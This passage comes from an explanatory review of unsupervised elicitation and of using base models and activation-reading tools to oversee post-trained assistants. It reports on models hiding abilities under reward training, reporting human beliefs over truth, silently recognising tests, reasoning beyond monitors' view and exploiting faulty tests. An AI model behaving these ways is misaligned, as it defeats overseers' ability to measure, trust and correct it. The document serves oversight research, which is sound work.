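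Bootstrapping also takes much less compute. ICM recalculates the score over all existing labels at each step, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of statements. ICM took hours on four H200 chips to label 256 statements with Llama-3.1-70B, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The original method may be less stable than its results suggest. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca with Wen and colleagues' settings, label accuracy reached about 75 per cent and then fell to 46 per cent. Someone without correct labels could not have known when to stop. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama is more likely to produce a number than a word. Removing the space improved the base model's answers, so part of the original gap came from the prompt.

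These results suggest that ICM works mostly by making the task clear, reusing the model's own labels and excluding contradictions. In a comment on the forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who supervised follow-up work said they had become more sceptical that mutual predictability is essential. But bootstrapping doesn't rule out that it is, because each new label depends on earlier ones and so tends to be predictable from them.

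There is better evidence that coherence affects how useful a set of labels is. Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, and the ICM labels still gave much better results. Mahbub, Pei and Feng ran a similar test in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), predicting how people in different countries or political groups answer surveys. Examples labelled by ICM worked as well as examples with the real majority answers, with accuracies of 71.7 against 71.2 per cent on one survey collection and 81.9 against 81.0 on another. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent lowered prediction accuracy by about eight points on both.

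One explanation is that ICM's errors are the errors the model would make anyway. They don't confuse the model the way random errors do, so the labels are effective training data, but training on them can also reinforce the model's systematic mistakes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account consistent with this explanation. It proves that maximising coherence amounts to preferring labels with a short description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short, and that this works when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data. If the data are supposed to be true, the model doesn't closely approximate that process where a misconception is widespread.

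ICM can also fail because the base model has too little knowledge. OLMo 3 7B's predictions were worse with the examples than without them on three of Mahbub and colleagues' four datasets.

More data does not remove the limit. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 statements to about 30,000, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 points. The unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 per cent accuracy. Large amounts of correctly labelled data probably teach the model something new, which no method based on the model's own labels can do.

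### Three stress tests

GSM8K and Alpaca are easy cases for these methods because true and false labels are about equally common, every question has an answer, and no feature of the text stands out more than whether the answer is right. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces datasets that each remove one of these conditions.

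They used Llama 3.1 base models and tested bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute, along with CCS and other probes fitted without labels. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training a probe on labelled easy statements, here about which of two numbers is larger, and then applying it to harder ones. The unsupervised probes had some help from the correct labels. Fitting such a probe doesn't establish which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers chose the end that matched those labels better.

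**A feature more prominent than truth.** Each GSM8K problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the model had to pick the right one. In one version, the prompt included an answer attributed to a professor, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2.

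The effect was stronger when the competing feature was a natural part of the text. The LIAR dataset contains political statements with one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Every method sorted the statements mostly by leaning when the prompt asked whether they were left-wing, and almost every method still did so when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping followed toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

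An overseer looking for malicious behaviour will mostly have examples of harmless behaviour. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten computer commands, including malicious sequences that downloaded and ran a harmful program. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling safe sequences from malicious ones. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use these sequences, so the imbalance can't affect it. It reached 0.87 in the 70B model but only 0.67 in the 8B model.

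The imbalance caused only part of the problem. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by the same researchers, notes that performance was already low with balanced data because of other prominent features, such as length. On GSM8K, CCS did clearly worse when all the training solutions were right, but as well as usual or better when all of them were wrong.

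The last dataset mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and scores near the middle to the opinions. The researchers measured the share of the total variance in scores that came from the mathematics scores. If the variance of the mathematics scores is nine times that of the political scores and the averages are equal, the share is 90 per cent. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50 per cent.

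All the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods stayed below 60 per cent, although some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. Their confidence was roughly the same on politics as on mathematics. Bootstrapping ended up marking every liberal opinion as correct, and some probes learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How much the two hopes recover

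The first of Canavan and colleagues' two hopes was to combine methods, so they trained a probe on the CCS loss and labelled easy statements together. Unsupervised training finds features that are prominent in the hard dataset, and the easy labels might exclude features that have nothing to do with truth.

The other hope is that truth is a prominent feature, even if it isn't the most prominent one. This was tried with ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, which pointed either in random directions or in the directions along which the activations varied most. One version weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the majority so far, and another by how well it did on the easy statements.

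The gains were unreliable. On LIAR, ensembles of the high-variance directions were the only methods that followed factual correctness more than political leaning when prompted to do so. The same ensembles failed to avoid toxicity in the online comments. No combined or ensemble method did well on all three challenges.

### Why the search can settle on the wrong distinction

The four statements about mountains and rivers show how the central failure happens. Suppose each statement now comes with the opinion of a professor, who endorses B and C but rejects A and D. The labels False, True, True, False had no pattern before and scored −2.77. Now they match the professor's opinions exactly, and the model might predict each label from the others with probability 0.95. These labels, only half of which are right, would then score −0.21, higher than the correct labels' −0.42.

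The consistency rule doesn't exclude these labels, because the professor never endorses two contradictory statements. A better search would only find these labels sooner. Any distinction that the model can recognise easily and that obeys the rules scores well, whether or not it separates true statements from false ones, so the search finds the true labels only if no other such distinction is more prominent.

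The human simulator is a problem here too. People's beliefs about a set of questions are usually coherent, and a base model has learned to predict them from trillions of words. Removing human labels takes away one reason for a model to report human beliefs instead of the truth, but a method that searches for the most coherent labels may still select those beliefs. The supervisor who commented on the forum post thinks the decisive test is a case where an AI knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

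The failure would also be hard to notice. In the professor example, the wrong labels score higher than the correct ones and contain no contradictions. Canavan and colleagues could detect such errors because they had the correct labels, but the methods are meant for tasks where nobody has them. They recommend testing new methods on datasets with these problems built in, though a method that passes could still fail on a real task for some other reason.

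## What a base model can and cannot do for an overseer

A developer who keeps the base checkpoint can use it to supply labels, correct the assistant's confidence, read suspicious text, train probes and find out what post-training changed. The table lists what each use requires and what is most likely to make it fail.

| Use | Access needed | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for confidence | Answer probabilities from both models on questions from the task | The base model is badly calibrated on the topic, or the assistant reasons at length before it answers |
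| Second reader of suspicious text | The assistant's text, and token probabilities from a base model | There is too little text, or no candidate description fits the hidden intention |
| Place to train probes | Activations from both models, and labelled examples | Post-training moved the direction or shifted the scores |
| Baseline for post-training | Both checkpoints, and the same prompts for each | The base model can't do the task in that format |

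The second reader is the easiest for an outsider to set up. Amram's likelihood scoring worked to some extent with another developer's base model, so an auditor could try it without the developer's help.

Probes require the most access, and the case for training them on the base model is fairly weak, because an overseer who has labels and the assistant's activations can fit a probe to the assistant directly. A probe trained on the base model is mainly useful as a check, since nothing the model learned in post-training can have influenced the fit. It has to target something the base model already represents. The truth direction carried over well to the assistant, but the refusal direction did not. Even a probe that still ranks cases correctly may need a new threshold.

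### Recalibrating an assistant from its base model

The best-developed use is correcting an assistant's confidence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, do this with a method they call Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA). It builds on temperature scaling, which divides the assistant's score g for each answer option by a constant τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

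q(option i) = exp(gᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ/τ)

A τ above 1 makes the model less confident. It never changes which option comes first, so accuracy stays the same. The usual way to choose τ is to fit it to questions with known answers, but DACA uses the base model's probabilities instead:

1. Collect questions from the task, without answers.
2. Record the probabilities that the base model and the assistant give to each option.
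3. Discard every question on which the two models prefer different options.
4. Choose the τ that minimises the KL divergence between the base model's probabilities and the assistant's rescaled ones on the remaining questions.
5. Use that τ for all the assistant's answers, including those the base model would dispute.

Step 3 is there because the base model's confidence is an estimate of how often its own answer is right. When the assistant gives a different answer, and post-training has made the assistant more accurate, the base model usually assigns too low a probability to the assistant's answer.

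Suppose the assistant answers four questions with two options each and is 98 per cent confident every time. On three of them the base model agrees, with 80 per cent confidence. On the fourth it gives the assistant's answer a probability of only 30 per cent. Fitting τ to the three agreements, as DACA does, gives about 2.8 and lowers the assistant's confidence to 80 per cent. Including the fourth question raises τ to about 5.3 and lowers the confidence to 67.5 per cent. If the assistant is right on 80 per cent of questions like the first three and 60 per cent of questions like the fourth, its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. DACA then leaves it 5 points overconfident, while fitting to all four questions makes it 7.5 points underconfident.

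Disputed questions raise the fitted temperature so much because no temperature can make the assistant prefer the other option. With two options, the closest the assistant can get to the base model's 0.3 is 0.5, which takes an infinite τ. Luo and colleagues state that τ goes to infinity whenever the base model gives the assistant's choice less than 1/k, where k is the number of options, but this isn't always true with more than two options. If the assistant rates two of four options almost equally and the base model strongly favours the one the assistant ranks second, a finite τ fits better. In practice, though, τ did climb to a very high value when they fitted it for Yi-1.5-9B-Chat to disputed questions alone.

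The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects. The "Reordered options" method needs no base model and asks the assistant each question with the options in different orders.

| Assistant | Uncorrected | Reordered options | DACA | Temperature fitted to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.115 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
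| Yi-1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.103 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.093 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with correct answers. The comparison slightly favors DACA, because each subject's τ was fitted to only a small set of questions, and temperature scaling would probably have done better with more correct answers. Part of the remaining error comes from small test sets. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above zero.

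DACA works after every stage of post-training. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the Allen Institute's versions of Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.149 after SFT, 0.251 after DPO and 0.252 after RL. DACA reduced these to 0.046, 0.054 and 0.060. The Brier scores for the three stages were 0.237, 0.282 and 0.282 before the correction, and almost identical to each other after it, at 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212. A single temperature can do little except undo inflated confidence, so this suggests that DPO and RL mostly inflated the model's confidence on these questions and did little further damage to its ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

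The method also works with a base model from another developer. Luo and colleagues used three small ones to recalibrate GPT-4o on MedMCQA. GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama-3-8B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B, and better-calibrated base models gave better results. An outsider can therefore use the method on a closed model if its developer shows users the probabilities of the answer options.

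*DiCal* (2026), a successor method, may do better still. It aims to correct changes in both how the model arrives at its answer and the final probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, it reports an expected calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.108 with no correction.

### Where the correction stops working

DACA assumes that the base model's confidence is accurate on the questions where the two models agree, which calibration over all questions doesn't guarantee. When a second, more accurate model picks the same answer, that is evidence for the answer, so the base model tends to be right more often than its confidence implies. The assistant is probably less accurate on the disputed questions, which pushes the error the other way. How well the two errors cancel depends on the task.

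For open-ended answers, Luo and colleagues ask each model whether an answer is correct, use the probability it gives to "Yes", and keep the cases where the base and post-trained models both favor "Yes" or both favor "No". On TruthfulQA, this cut the expected calibration error of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 0.310 to 0.052.

A base model's judgements of this kind can have a low ECE and still be useless. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had base models judge all four options of each MMLU question in turn, Gemma 3 4B's probability of "True" had an ECE of 0.021, but its Brier score was 0.188, the same as a model would get by replying "25 per cent" every time. The Llama 3.1 70B base model had a similar ECE, 0.027, but a Brier score of 0.099, so its judgements were informative. Anyone choosing a base model as a reference should check its Brier score on some questions with known answers.

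The correction also can't separate knowledge from guesses if the assistant gives both the same confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are themselves poorly calibrated when they write out their reasoning, so the correction has no good reference for an assistant that reasons at length. This is probably the most serious practical limit, because many current assistants reason at length.

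### Whether to test base models for dangerous abilities

Some researchers want developers to test base models, as well as finished assistants, for dangerous abilities. They worry that reward training can teach a model not to display an ability without removing it. For example, a chess program rewarded for close games and punished for winning would get a low rating in any ordinary test, even though it would need to be very good at chess to keep the games close.

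Others reply that current post-training does the reverse for most of the abilities that matter. Developers reward models for success at programming, mathematics and long independent tasks, so a base model will usually do worse at these, even with careful prompting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the GPT-4 base model performed poorly on its agent tasks. The Olmo 3 base model failed most of the HumanEval problems that its post-trained versions solved. Testing only the base model would therefore badly understate what the assistant can do.

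The reply concedes that assistants may refuse or make little effort on tasks such as planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. It proposes testing a "helpful-only" model, trained to do every task as well as possible with no safety restrictions, or briefly fine-tuning the assistant on the kind of task in question. This seems the better test for these abilities, since it combines the skills added by post-training with a willingness to use them.

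But the reply covers only abilities that developers reward or deliberately suppress. Developers neither measure nor reward many of the distinctions that post-training weakens, such as calibrated probabilities for guesses, an even choice among equally good answers, variety in the stories a model might tell, and accurate predictions of how people behave in a bargaining game. A helpful-only model would probably have the same problems, because its training is much the same apart from the refusals. A base model is therefore the natural comparison for these abilities, and a developer who never tests it may not notice the change.

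### An answer that may not be an attempt to answer

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to any test that treats a base model's output as its best attempt at a correct answer. Pretraining rewards likely text, and a wrong answer can be likely even in excellent sources. For example, a textbook may print a question, a tempting wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. A base model that continues "Question: … Answer:" with "C. The answer is incorrect because…" has predicted such a book well. In the data used to pretrain OLMo 2, Chan and colleagues found passages where a common mistake about supply and demand and a faulty solution to a problem in Bayesian inference were included deliberately.

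A correct answer can be an accident too. Researchers have identified a mechanism in base models that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" by suppressing the repeated name and producing the other one. A rule of this kind would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, the valid conclusion, because A and B each occur twice and C only once. For the same reason, it would also give C after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where C doesn't follow. Chan and colleagues argue that simple patterns like this can produce both the apparent logic and the apparent fallacies of base models, and that neither is much evidence about assistants.

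The objection is strongest against a base model's answers to a bare question. Worked examples weaken it, because after five correct answers a sixth is the likely continuation. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the confidence of base models prompted this way matched their accuracy, which would be hard to explain if the models were often imitating deliberate mistakes. In Shrivastava and colleagues' experiments, even randomly labelled examples brought out much of what a base model could distinguish. Probes and likelihood scoring avoid most of the problem, since neither asks the base model a question. An overseer should therefore be wary of a base model's failures, which may only mean that the prompt didn't make a correct answer likely.

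### Counting what a model lost and gained

Average scores are a poor way to find out what post-training changed. If a model forgets one president's name and learns another's, its average score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares models question by question. It counts a question as forgotten if the earlier model gets it right and the later one gets it wrong, and as gained in the opposite case.

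Lucky guesses would inflate both counts, so they subtract the number of changes that guessing alone would produce. If a test has k options per question, and a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after training, the corrected share of forgotten questions is

F − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where F is the raw share, and negative results count as zero. The correction for gains is the same. Say a base model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right and its assistant 750. The average has risen by 5 points, but this could come from 150 gains and 100 losses. Guessing accounts for 0.3 × 0.25 / 3, or 25 questions, in each direction, which leaves 125 gains and 75 losses.

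Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 groups of questions. They call forgetting low below 10 per cent, moderate from 10 to 20 and high above that. Instruction tuning brought clear gains in mathematics but caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason brought larger gains in mathematics and logic. It generally caused low forgetting, but forgetting was moderate for knowledge and high for culture. Larger models tended to forget less.

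Harmon and colleagues point out that some of these losses are failures to bring out knowledge the model still has. When they used a chat prompt to test models that had been further pretrained on code, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, partly because they buried their answers in code. Much less was missing when the prompt included worked examples. Some models trained to reason about code refused to answer with a letter when the options were numbers. The main comparison also gave base models worked examples but gave instruction-tuned models a chat template with step-by-step reasoning, so it doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

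A base model makes a poor tie-breaker. In the example with 1,000 questions, only the assistant is right on 150 and only the base model is right on 100. An overseer who always sided with the base model would therefore end up with 50 fewer right answers than the assistant gave. Siding with the base model only on questions about culture might help, but the overseer would need questions with known answers to find out.

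Mixing the old weights back in isn't a reliable repair either. Harmon and colleagues took three post-trained or further pretrained models and averaged each one's weights with those of the checkpoint it came from. Even a small share of the earlier weights made two of the models perform worse. The third had small overall gains along with moderate forgetting. Laubrock's stitched models haven't been tested as assistants.

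### What later training adds, and what pretraining already contains

An overseer can't use a base model to discover what the assistant learned later, however good the prompt. If RL has taught an assistant a new way to exploit a faulty test, the base checkpoint contains no record of it. The base model may still assign the resulting text a higher probability under a description such as "an assistant that cheats", but only if cheating leaves traces that the model already associates with those words. This limit also explains how DACA treats disagreements, because the base model is least reliable as a judge where training has changed the answer.

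The second limit is that a recent base model may already show some assistant behaviour. OLMo 3 7B, for example, became much more sycophantic during mid-training, when its developers added instruction data. Web pages collected since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 also contain many chatbot answers. Even if all this text lacks the special markers of a chat template, as Chan and colleagues assume, a model can still learn from it how assistants talk.

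This makes a base model easier to use, because it is more likely to answer a question, but less independent, because it is also more likely to share the assistant's habits. An overseer who wants a comparison from before any assistant training may need a checkpoint from before mid-training. Such checkpoints exist for a few open models, including OLMo 3, but they lack whatever else the model learned in that stage.

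### Who has the base model

Anyone can download the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. OLMo and Apertus also have public checkpoints from the stages in between. Most of the evidence about base models comes from these families, which are far weaker than the strongest models now in use.

Luo and colleagues note that the base versions of closed models are usually unavailable. The developers may still have them. Anthropic's researchers, for example, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model in their work on personas. An outside auditor needs the developer's permission, but wouldn't always need a copy of the weights. An interface that returned the base model's token probabilities would be enough for recalibration, likelihood scoring and most question-by-question comparisons. Only probes, patching and stitching require access to the network's internals. Even an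 interface limited to token probabilities carries some risk, because a base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

### Reading the deployed model directly

An overseer with access to the assistant's activations may not need the base model. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools for monitoring and investigating its current models because it worries that a model's written reasoning is becoming a worse guide to its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A base model that reads the assistant's text has the same weakness, because it can only use what the assistant writes.

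*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. The tool starts as two copies of the model. The first learns to describe an activation in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. RL rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain information about the activation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors with the tool were better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and could succeed without access to its training data.

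Simpler tools, such as the Jacobian lens, list the concepts active in a model's middle layers. The lens estimates how small changes at a layer affect what the model later produces, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, making a separate estimate for each group and giving little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

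These tools cover what the base model can't because they read the deployed model, including everything it learned in post-training. Their main weakness is that a fluent description may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward reconstruction and don't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions. They did find that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods. The describing model also starts as a copy of the model under study, so it could share that model's blind spots. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations. A base model's reading is cruder, but post-training can't have distorted it, so it is a useful second opinion when both approaches can be applied to the same question.

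Both approaches also rely on words to describe an activation or state a suspected intention. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well one language model can convey a concept to another. The first model labels texts according to an instruction, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. The second sees only the texts and labels and writes its guess at the instruction. The first model then applies the new instruction to fresh texts, and the researchers measure how closely the two sets of labels match.

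Across 1,200 concepts, models did well on those that depend on a local pattern, such as the surprise ending. Even much larger models seemed likely to miss others, such as "comic voice", although people agreed moderately or strongly on 76 per cent of the concepts with this limit. The experiment didn't involve activations, so it is only indirect evidence about tools that read them. It suggests that any written description will omit some of what a model distinguishes. A probe has an advantage for those distinctions because it needs labelled examples rather than a description of the concept.
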